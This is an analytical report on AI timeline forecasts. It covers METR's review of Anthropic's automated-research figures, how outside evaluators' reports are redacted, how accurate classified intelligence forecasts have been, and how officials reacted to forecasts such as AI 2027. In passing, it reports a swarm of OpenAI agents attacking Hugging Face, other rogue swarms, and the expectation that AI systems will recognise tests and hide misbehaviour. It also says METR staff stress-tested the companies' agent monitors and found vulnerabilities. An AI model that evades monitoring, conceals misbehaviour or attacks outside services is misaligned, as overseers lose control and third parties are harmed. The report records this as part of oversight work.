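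The difference also affected a safety rule, Anthropic's threshold for early warning that AI is speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, went further in November. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

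METR published this review on November 5 as well, almost three months after the report it covered. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought it should request one next time. A review published on the same day as the report would have corrected "less than two" before people based forecasts on it.

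### How much readers already knew

Mowshowitz, who thought people should already have believed the companies' own statements, changed his views only slightly after reading the assessment. Several figures were available before November:

- In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.
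- In July, Kwa (2026) used that figure to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.
- In September, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. The 1.7 in the Haiku system card was also public before METR reported.

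There were good reasons to doubt this evidence, though a reader who had accepted all of it would have learned little from the headline figure of 2. Kwa's calculation concerns the output of researchers, which can double without doubling the speed at which models improve, and he noted that others at METR disagreed with him. Claude had checked his mathematics, but no other person had. The system cards came from a company that was preparing to sell shares. Well-informed outsiders had expected far less. Mowshowitz mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

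The reviewers' initial scepticism makes METR's conclusion more persuasive, because people who change their minds after seeing the evidence are less likely to have found what they were hoping for. They could still have been swayed by 11 weeks of conversations with people who believed in the acceleration, and outsiders can't rule this out because most of the evidence is hidden. Mowshowitz is right that the companies had disclosed the direction of the change and much of its size. METR added an independent check on the companies' numbers, the data from unreleased models and the discovery that the August wording was misleading.

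### The terms that evaluators got in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer-term arrangements for outside evaluators that autumn. McCandlish described Anthropic's arrangement as separate from the work that led to METR's assessment. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

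| Arrangement | Access | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August–October | Internal data and interviews, with some requests refused | Remove any non-public information, but not change the conclusions |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More, because these evaluators have more limited rights to publish |
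| Evaluators embedded at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each organisation | Redact confidential information and request delays |

As written, Anthropic's new terms are better for readers than those of the August–October assessment, because "narrow" redactions should remove less evidence than a right to remove anything non-public. Much depends on who decides what is narrow, and outsiders can judge that only from what METR publishes. A useful test would be whether METR's first embedded report includes the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November.

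OpenAI chose more evaluators, which gives readers a chance to see whether the evaluators agree. But four organisations with separate scopes may never examine the same question, in which case they can't check one another's findings. OpenAI's right to request delays matters more for forecasts than for most research, because a delay shortens the warning a forecast gives.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This means it could notice, for example, that the two companies use the word "automated" for very different amounts of human supervision, which an evaluator working with only one of them could not. But if METR misjudges something, it may make the same mistake at both companies, and no other independent reviewer would have the same access to point this out. METR has also done narrower work at each company. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring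 its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

Companies take a risk when they share secrets with an evaluator. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. An evaluator that wants fewer redactions and wider access will need security that companies trust, because a leak of Anthropic's research data would do the harm McCandlish was trying to prevent.

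### Questions to ask of a redacted forecast

An independent review should change a reader's estimate less if the reviewer would often reach the same conclusion even when it was false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's progress has doubled. A good reviewer would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. If that reviewer reports a doubling, the reader's estimate should rise to 63% (0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2)). If the evidence is so ambiguous that the two rates are 60% and 40%, the estimate should rise only to 39%. Redactions leave readers unsure how reliable a reviewer's conclusion is, and the following questions can help them find out.

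1. **Could the company have stopped publication?** If it could, readers may be seeing only the reviews it liked. Suppose a company commissions three reviews, each with a 20% chance of wrongly reaching the conclusion it wants. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the company needs to release only that one.
2. **What did the reviewer ask for and not get?** A refusal can matter more than a redaction, because nobody outside the company has seen the missing evidence. The reviewer should at least describe the request.
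3. **Does the reviewer agree with the reasons for the redactions?** A company's explanation is worth more if the reviewer, who has read the hidden passages, confirms it for each redaction.
4. **Which numbers are measurements, and how many reviewers agreed with the judgements?** If five people privately estimated the same quantity, publishing all five answers would show how much the result depends on who was in the room. It would give competitors nothing.
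5. **What would the forecast be without the hidden evidence?** If the estimates with and without it are close, readers can mostly ignore the redactions. If they are years apart, the forecast is mainly a request for trust.
6. **When did the reviewer stop collecting evidence?** METR published a week after its work at Anthropic ended. At twice the old pace, a finding that is six months old has missed what would once have been a year of progress.
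7. **Has anyone with a different view seen the same evidence?** For a forecast of fast progress, the most useful second reviewer is someone who expected slow progress and is free to disagree in public.
8. **When will outsiders be able to check?** Some secrets expire. If Anthropic releases Model 4, or a model much like it, anyone will be able to run the public benchmarks on it and compare the scores with the trend that METR reported. A company could also set a date for publishing the redacted passages.

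## Classified forecasts and who in government reads them

A government can keep a timeline forecast from the public by classifying it, and officials who disclose it can lose their jobs and may go to prison. Supporters of classified forecasts argue that secret information makes the forecasts more accurate, while critics argue that few people use a document that is so hard to get. Researchers and official inquiries have examined both claims, mostly using forecasts of wars, elections and nuclear weapons rather than AI.

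### How a forecast becomes classified

The main American rules on classification come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Certain officials can classify information that the government produced, owns or controls, if its subject is on a list that includes military plans, intelligence sources and technology related to national security. They must also expect its release to cause damage that they can identify or describe. Information is Top Secret if that damage would be exceptionally grave, Secret if it would be serious, and Confidential if it would be less severe. Nobody may classify a document merely to avoid embarrassment.

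Most classified documents don't need a new classification decision, because an analyst who uses a classified source has to copy its markings into the new document. Suppose an analyst starts with a public forecast that gives a Chinese company even odds of building a superhuman AI researcher by 2030. An intercepted message about a hidden data centre then leads the analyst to move the date to 2029. The new date is classified at the same level as the message, though the original forecast stays public. Even a one-year change could lead Chinese officials who learned of it to start looking for the leak.

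An official needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know to read the new forecast, and the last requirement excludes most people who have a clearance. Agencies also put their most sensitive intelligence in separate compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. Members of Congress have access because they hold office and don't need a clearance, but their staff need one. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) describes agencies creating extra compartments because of disputes over jurisdiction, a practice that was supposed to end after the attacks 25 years earlier.

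The most formal American forecast is the National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint judgment on a question. The National Intelligence Council drafts it, the agencies negotiate the text, and any agency that still disagrees can record its dissent. The main conclusions, called key judgments, come first.

These estimates usually express probabilities in words. Under a 2015 directive, "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, so "AI will likely automate AI research by 2030" could mean anything from slightly better than even odds to four in five. Before analysts had such a scale, misunderstandings could be worse. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* recalls a military evaluation that gave the 1961 plan to invade Cuba "a fair chance" of success. One of the people who wrote it meant "not too good", but President Kennedy allegedly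 thought it meant better odds.

### How officials make an unclassified summary

Officials can declassify part of the original text, usually the key judgments, or write a separate paper for the public. Each paragraph of a classified document has its own classification marking, so editors can see which ones they can use unchanged. They reword the others to give the judgment without the source. For example, "An intercepted call shows" might become "we assess". The agencies that supplied the intelligence then check that nobody could work out where it came from, and an authorized official approves the release.

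This process removes evidence by design, but it can keep a forecast's probabilities, its conditions and any note that an agency disagrees. These details seldom reveal a source, and readers need all three to judge how certain a forecast date is.

### Whether secret information makes forecasts more accurate

In 2010, US intelligence officials opened a prediction market on their classified network. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell options that pay out if an event happens. If an option that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance of the event. This market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people had made roughly 190,000 forecasts by the time funding ended in 2020.

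The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, also paid outside teams to collect forecasts from volunteers without access to classified information. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, did best. Seth Goldstein of IARPA and his colleagues compared its forecasts with the classified market's on 139 questions between the autumn of 2013 and the early summer of 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that its best method was 34.7% more accurate. The volunteers' error score was 0.15 and the analysts' was 0.23, where lower is better.

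The winning method combined superforecasters with ordinary volunteers, and nobody compared individual superforecasters with individual analysts. Many people nevertheless retell the result as superforecasters beating intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure appeared in a *Washington Post* column in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed, so it must have come at least partly from something other than this comparison.

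Much of the volunteers' lead came from how the project combined their forecasts. Its algorithm took each person's latest forecast, gave more weight to people with better records, and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports that volunteers trading in their own market did about as well as the analysts, and that a simple average of volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues chose the best method after seeing the results, which makes it look slightly better than it is, although several other methods came within 2% of it.

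Comparing the two markets is the more informative way to judge the value of secrets, and it shows almost no advantage from having them. But the markets had different traders. The volunteers may have been better forecasters, in which case the analysts' secrets could have made up for their weaker forecasting. The classified market also had too little trading to work well, since only people with access to the network could take part. A better experiment would give secret reports to a random half of a group of analysts and ask everyone the same questions.

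In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared intelligence reports with a classified prediction market. Everyone in their study had access to secrets. They took 99 forecasts from 41 respected intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the market. The reports rarely contained numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. With outcomes scored as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, the market's probabilities were off by an average of 0.302, and those from the reports by 0.416.

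The market's fresher information doesn't seem to explain its lead. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, the average error fell only to 0.394, and the market's advantage was smaller for the oldest reports. The reports' vagueness is a bigger problem. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, their readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

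Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argued that the study had partly measured the readers' own judgment instead of the reports' accuracy. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before interpreting the report, and the forecasts were strongly correlated with the interpretations. The readers' own forecasts, made alone, were about as accurate as the market's. So the evidence that the market beat the reports is weaker than the two averages suggest.

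Stastny and Lehner's figures also show that it is easy to look accurate on questions like these, because only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered 0% every time would have warned of none of the 18, but their average error would have been about 0.18, lower than that of the market or the reports. This is partly because the measure rewards extreme answers.

Readers of a report usually moved their own forecasts towards its conclusion, which didn't reliably make them more accurate. In 37 cases, though, they moved the opposite way, and in 32 of those they became more accurate. They had evidently learned something from the analysis that its writers had missed or weighed differently. Readers can't learn this from a summary that gives only the conclusion.

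The best results come from Canada, where *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability, such as a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

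Mandel and Barnes used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074. Someone who always gave the same probability, based only on how often such events happened, would have scored 0.24. But the analysts were too cautious, especially on hard or important questions. When Mandel and Barnes moved the probabilities closer to 0% and 100%, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) reports the same mix of accuracy and excessive caution in a later set of forecasts.

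Nobody without access to classified information answered the Canadian questions, so the study can't show how much that information helped. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague to score with certainty. The numbers appeared only in internal versions, so the ministers and officials who read the finished reports never saw them.

| Study | Who had access to secrets | Main result |
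|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, 139 questions | Analysts, but not the volunteers | Volunteers' best method won by 34.7%; the two groups' markets were about equal |
| Stastny and Lehner, 99 questions | Everyone | Average error of 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports |
| Mandel and Barnes (2014), 1,514 forecasts | The Canadian analysts, with no comparison group | 94% on the right side of 50% |

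Governments could get much better evidence of how accurate their forecasts are by scoring the old ones in their archives, but few do. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser) found that US intelligence agencies did not systematically score their estimates, and *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most other countries' agencies didn't either. An official who receives a classified forecast of when an AI milestone will be reached will therefore probably not know how accurate the agency's earlier forecasts were.

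### Why AI timelines may be different

Most questions on the classified market stayed open for a few months to a year, and the Canadian forecasts covered about a year at most. Forecasters on such questions can learn from hundreds of outcomes, while an AI timeline forecaster may wait years for one. Predicting no change works well for short-term questions about coups and border clashes, but poorly in a field that changes as quickly as AI. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters were among those who underestimated AI progress the most.

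Technical expertise may also help more in forecasting machine learning than in forecasting politics, because people need to understand how models improve with scale before they can extrapolate. This suspicion comes from technicalities and colleagues, who put only 40% confidence in it and had few studies to go on.

Secret information could be more useful for forecasting AI than it was for forecasting geopolitics, but much of it belongs to companies. Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins, told the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence that the most important data about AI come from private companies. METR's findings from inside Anthropic changed several independent forecasts. An intelligence agency that has never seen such data may know less about the most advanced American AI than METR's staff do. Its advantage is in foreign AI programmes, about which it may have the only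 evidence.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The closest historical parallel to a secret AI timeline is the American effort to predict when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. Declassified CIA documents give several of the predicted dates. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, wrote that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable.

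The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949, almost four years before the date forecast as most probable. The early limit was a worse mistake, because a planner preparing for the fastest plausible case would have chosen mid-1950 and still been ten months late. A median can miss by four years without being a bad forecast if the distribution is wide. But when an event arrives before the date forecasters considered barely possible, they were far too confident.

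The analysts had secret information but still overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. They believed that a shortage of uranium would slow the Soviet programme, and they didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned about the American design. Secrecy may have made the forecast worse, since geologists and physicists outside the government could not challenge the assumption about uranium. But some insiders had come closer. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the American bomb project's science, had warned that another capable country could catch up in three or four years.

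Secrecy inside the government also slowed the correction. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test on September 3, and a small group of officials and scientists spent the next two weeks working out what it was. On September 20, a CIA memorandum repeated that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. Officials who relied on the memorandum were using a forecast that colleagues with better access already knew was wrong.

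Forecasts of foreign AI programmes could fail in the same way. An agency might forecast a late date for China because it assumes a lack of advanced chips will slow the country down, and overlook smuggled chips, stolen model weights or a more efficient training method. If the agency published that assumption, even without the supporting intelligence, outside experts could challenge it.

### Whether officials use classified forecasts

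Few analysts used the classified prediction market's forecasts, though they had access to them. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market while it operated. The National Intelligence Council took over the market and then returned it to IARPA, which did not see running a permanent system as its job.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such a project could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacles they implied. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics. For example, analysts who had built careers on their expertise gained nothing by citing a crowd, and some feared that managers would judge them on their numbers. Fifty-six percent mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only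 8% thought the system was too hard to use. The interviewees all knew about these projects already, so they weren't typical officials.

Classification can't explain this neglect, since the potential users had access. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts came from volunteers without clearances, and the people interviewed knew of no attempt to use those in finished reports either. Classification may even increase a forecast's influence on the people who do read it. A commenter on technicalities and colleagues' review cites experiments on the "secrecy heuristic", in which people rated information as higher quality when they believed it was secret.

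Classification matters more when the intended readers are busy politicians. In September 2002, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons before voting on whether to authorise a war, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks. It was around 90 pages long, and members of Congress could read it only in two guarded rooms, without their staff. Aides who looked after the document told the *Washington Post* in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary.

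More than six senators later said they had read it, so the aides' figure may be too low. Many others attended briefings, but the great majority of the 77 senators and 296 representatives who voted for the war probably never opened the full text. A senior official told reporters in July 2003 that President Bush had not read all of it either.

Most legislators, and all of the public, relied on other versions of the estimate. On October 4, 2002, a week before the final vote, the CIA released an unclassified paper of about 25 pages. The classified estimate forecast when Iraq could have a nuclear weapon, so we can compare what each group of readers learned.

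| | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq obtains bomb material abroad | A weapon within several months to a year | A weapon within a year |
| Iraq makes its own material | Probably no weapon until 2007 to 2009 | Probably no weapon until the last half of the decade |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Found no persuasive evidence of a revived programme and would not predict a date | Left out |
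| Aluminium tubes that might be for enriching uranium | The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau disagreed | "Some" specialists disagreed, without naming their agencies |
| Phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" | Used throughout | Often removed |

The public version kept the dates almost unchanged but omitted the State Department analysts' objection that no date made sense, because they doubted that there was a programme to forecast. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. Publishing the omitted material listed in the table would not have exposed a source.

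Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee at the time, later wrote that the differences between the versions made him question whether the White House was telling the truth. He voted against the war. But the Senate inquiry found that most of the estimate's key judgments were overstated or unsupported, so even legislators who read every page would have been misled. Investigators in Iraq concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. Wider access would have let more people see that the agencies disagreed, but not which agencies were right.

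On December 3, 2007, the government released the key judgments of an intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, making an exception to the director of national intelligence's recent advice against publishing such judgments. Unlike the Iraq paper, this was the agencies' own text, with its confidence levels and dissents. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

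In the published text, the agencies also judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably be technically able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. They considered late 2009 possible but very unlikely, and acknowledged that it might take until after 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought it unlikely before 2013. In April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry said Iran would need about two months to produce enough material for a bomb, so Iran had gained the capability within the published range.

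The release made President Bush feel less free to use military force. He wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had "tied my hands on the military side", because he could not explain an attack on a programme that his own agencies had called inactive. If the estimate had stayed secret, it could still have persuaded Bush, but his critics could not have quoted it. Diplomatic pressure continued after the release, and the UN Security Council imposed a third round of sanctions in March 2008.

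Publication also led to misunderstanding. Headlines reported that Iran had stopped its weapons programme, but a footnote limited that finding to weapons design and secret uranium work. Iran was still openly enriching uranium, which is the slowest part of making a bomb. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, later explained that the key judgments were not written for the public and would have been worded differently if they had been.

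These two cases support part of the critics' claim. Guarded rooms and a ban on staff kept the number of readers of the Iraq estimate low in 2002, and publication in 2007 let everyone use the Iran estimate in argument. But the cases differ in more than secrecy. The Iraq estimate supported a policy the White House already wanted, and many legislators may have made up their minds before it arrived. The Iran estimate was news because it contradicted the administration. An estimate that agrees with everyone might go unread whether it is secret or public.

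### What is public about the government's AI timelines

US intelligence agencies published the 2026 edition of their unclassified Annual Threat Assessment on March 18. According to The Cipher Brief, they called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. The Cipher Brief's account includes no estimate of how likely China is to meet that goal, and no date by which any country might automate AI research or build AGI.

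The agencies' secret sources could help most with China. Public estimates put its best open models three to seven months behind the leading American ones. Carlos Perez, a security specialist at TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. An agency that knew how good those models were would have a better starting point for a forecast than any outsider.

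On August 31, 2026, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence published its review of reforms made after the 2001 attacks. The committee urged the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and, in a recommendation about "black swan" risks, warned that AI could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. Neither that recommendation nor the passage on emerging technologies includes a timeline. This isn't surprising given the review's subject, but Buchanan testified to the committee that AI was advancing faster than government institutions were adapting.

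The committee also called overclassification a "durable problem" and asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to look for ways to share more intelligence in unclassified form, possibly with AI's help. It recommended that the agencies exchange more information with private companies as well. An agency that forecasts AI progress needs both, because company researchers without clearances can't point out technical mistakes in a forecast they aren't allowed to see.

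The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse the likely path of advanced AI over several time horizons, including technologies that could lead to AGI. It must also assess what adversaries are doing and propose how the Pentagon should adopt, oversee and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

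The committee could fulfil these duties without giving any probabilities. It might describe what the Pentagon should do if AGI arrives in two, five or ten years without estimating which is most likely. Congress often asks for defence reports in unclassified form with a classified annex. The committee could follow that pattern by putting its scenarios in the public part and its forecast dates in the annex.

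These public documents leave the most important facts about any classified AI forecast unknown:

- whether the agencies have produced a joint estimate of when AI will automate AI research or reach a similar milestone
- how they define the milestone, and what probability they give it by each date
- whether they have used confidential data from American AI companies, or only intelligence about foreign ones
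- which officials and members of Congress have read a forecast, and whether they read more than a summary
- how accurate the government's earlier AI forecasts were.

Outsiders can't infer much from an agency's silence about AI timelines. An agency with no forecast, one that expects AGI in 2045, and one that expects it next year could all have released the same public documents.

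## How officials have responded to published forecasts

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have reached senior officials. The US vice-president said he had read one, the president of the European Commission repeated others in a speech, and a Senate subcommittee heard one from the forecaster. It is much harder to show that a forecast changed what a government did. The table gives four grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

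| Grade | What would establish it | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| An official read a forecast | The official's own statement | Vance on *AI 2027* |
| An official cited it | A speech or document that repeats it, with a source that outsiders can trace | Von der Leyen's budget speech |
| An official changed position | A record of the earlier view, the later view and the forecast's part in the change | No clear example |
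| An official took an action that would not otherwise have happened | All of the above, plus evidence of what would have happened without the forecast | No clear example |

Officials may read forecasts without mentioning them, so public statements probably understate how many officials read them. Citations can also overstate a forecast's influence, because an official who has already chosen a policy can quote whichever forecast supports it.

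### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* came out, Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance didn't name the paper or the guest. The Irish Examiner wrote that he "appeared to reference" *AI 2027*, which is almost certainly right, since Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had just been a guest on Douthat's podcast.

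Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. thezvi reproduces the exchange in *AI #117*.

People who wanted a pause disagreed about Vance's answer. Some thought the scenario had failed, because the White House still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others found it remarkable that Vance did not dismiss the idea at once, given that American policymakers had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade. Mowshowitz took the second view and read the answer as an opening bid, in which the United States might pause if it had to and China paused too.

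Vance doesn't seem to have accepted the scenario's dates. Earlier in the interview he said he expected change to be relatively slow. He thought truck drivers would work better hours for higher pay, and he was more worried about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots than about mass unemployment. But he said cybersecurity could disappear "very soon".

The interview is good evidence that a forecast reached Vice President Vance within weeks. Showing that it changed his position would require knowing what he thought about a pause before he read it.

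### White House advisers and the missing take-off

On August 9, 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He wrote that the pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he was pleased that five major American companies were competing, but conceded that this could change.

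Sacks described the summer of 2025 accurately, but his description was weak evidence against *AI 2027* because the scenario put the take-off in 2027. Someone who expected a take-off that year would also have predicted close competition between companies in 2025.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to later dates that winter. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised the scenario from the start, describes another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, as angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods". The phrase is Marcus's own. If the description is fair, Krishnan, like many newspapers, had mistakenly treated 2027 as the date the group was confident of.

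Marcus also makes the much larger claim that the United States had built its "entire national policy" on AI around an unsound idea. He thinks the White House took its cues from podcasts that promoted *AI 2027* and gave critics like him no chance to reply. If he is right, the scenario belongs in the last row of the table.

The order of events counts against him. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, list the administration's main decisions on AI, and we can compare them with Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI at the time:

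| Date | Kokotajlo's median | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | President Trump ordered the removal of barriers to AI development |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The Pentagon's AI strategy put the risks of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment" |
| June 2026 | About mid-2029 | A presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models faster |

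The January 2025 order came more than two months before *AI 2027* was published. Kokotajlo then moved his median more than three years later and partly reversed the change, while the administration kept pushing for speed. If the administration's policy had depended on this forecast, the policy should have changed at least once. Marcus could reply that officials believed in short timelines generally, perhaps because company executives did. But a government that mainly wants to beat China has a reason to hurry whatever date it expects.

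By November 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates were earlier again. An adviser who thinks a later date discredits a warning should also find the warning more credible when the date moves earlier. Otherwise, the adviser isn't basing that view on the forecast. Sacks acknowledged that things could change, which leaves him room to update in either direction.

### The sources behind von der Leyen's "next year"

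In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the Commission had previously expected AI to "approach human reasoning" only around 2050. It now expected this "already next year".

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out why. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied its sources, which were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. All three run companies that profit if governments and investors expect rapid progress. The article mentions no survey, forecasting model or analysis by the Commission's own scientists.

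More than 70 AI scientists then asked von der Leyen to retract the claim, according to RTÉ. They also asked her to scrutinise companies' marketing and seek impartial evidence. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reprints their letter, which says the Commission disclosed its sources only after "a lengthy process" and calls the executives' statements marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology". A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Shrishak, who works for the Irish Council, had signed the letter himself.

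The scientists were right that the Commission had relied on people with an interest in the answer. The Commission also seems to have dropped those people's caveats. Amodei's 2024 essay allowed for a much later date than 2026, but von der Leyen gave a single year and said "we expect".

They had a weaker case for treating the date itself as hype. In November 2026, thezvi reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Nobody can score von der Leyen's prediction, because "approach human reasoning" has no definition, but 2026 now looks much closer to correct than 2050. An official who repeats a biased source can turn out to be roughly right, but she can't know this in advance unless somebody independent checks.

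This is the clearest case of a politician citing a timeline forecast, and outsiders could trace it only because European law let them ask. There is less evidence that the date affected policy. Mowshowitz, commenting at the time, found only a flexible budget and some investments in response, and thought this feeble for such a dramatic forecast. The head of the Commission might well ask for a flexible budget without such a forecast. Von der Leyen's interest in safety rules also came earlier, since she was urging AI companies to adopt a code of conduct in 2023.

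### Kokotajlo's testimony to the Senate

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, which Josh Hawley chairs. He published his opening statement as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He told the senators that AI companies could automate the whole AI research process "any year now", and guessed there was about a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028.

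Kokotajlo spent a few sentences of his five-minute talk on the forecast. He spent more time on an incident that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the swarm had about a thousand agents, while the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives 700. He warned that a company that automated its research would have swarms hundreds of times larger, and that people would depend on AI-written explanations to understand what the swarms were doing. He also expected AI systems to become better at recognising tests and hiding misbehaviour.

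He made two requests:

- **More transparency.** Several swarms had gone rogue, but METR had been able to investigate only one incident, with six days on OpenAI's premises.
- **Less computing power for AI research.** Recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about half of theirs on it. If they cut this to 10%, for example, they would slow the race and free the rest for safety research and customers.

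Some of these requests depend on the forecast date much more than others. A senator who expects automated research in 2050 could still support more transparency, which is a small burden on companies, but would have much less reason to make them move four-fifths of their research computing to other uses. If the forecast persuaded anyone, the effect should appear mainly as support for the computing limit.

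Kokotajlo also said how to tell whether such a policy was working. If companies really slowed down, he said, the trends towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards.

One viewer of the hearing commented that Hawley wanted clear legal liability for AI companies whose products cause harm. Kokotajlo had agreed that this was necessary but not sufficient. Liability doesn't require a view about timelines, because a court can act whenever the harm occurs. But if a company is months from automating its research, a penalty years later may come too late to influence it.

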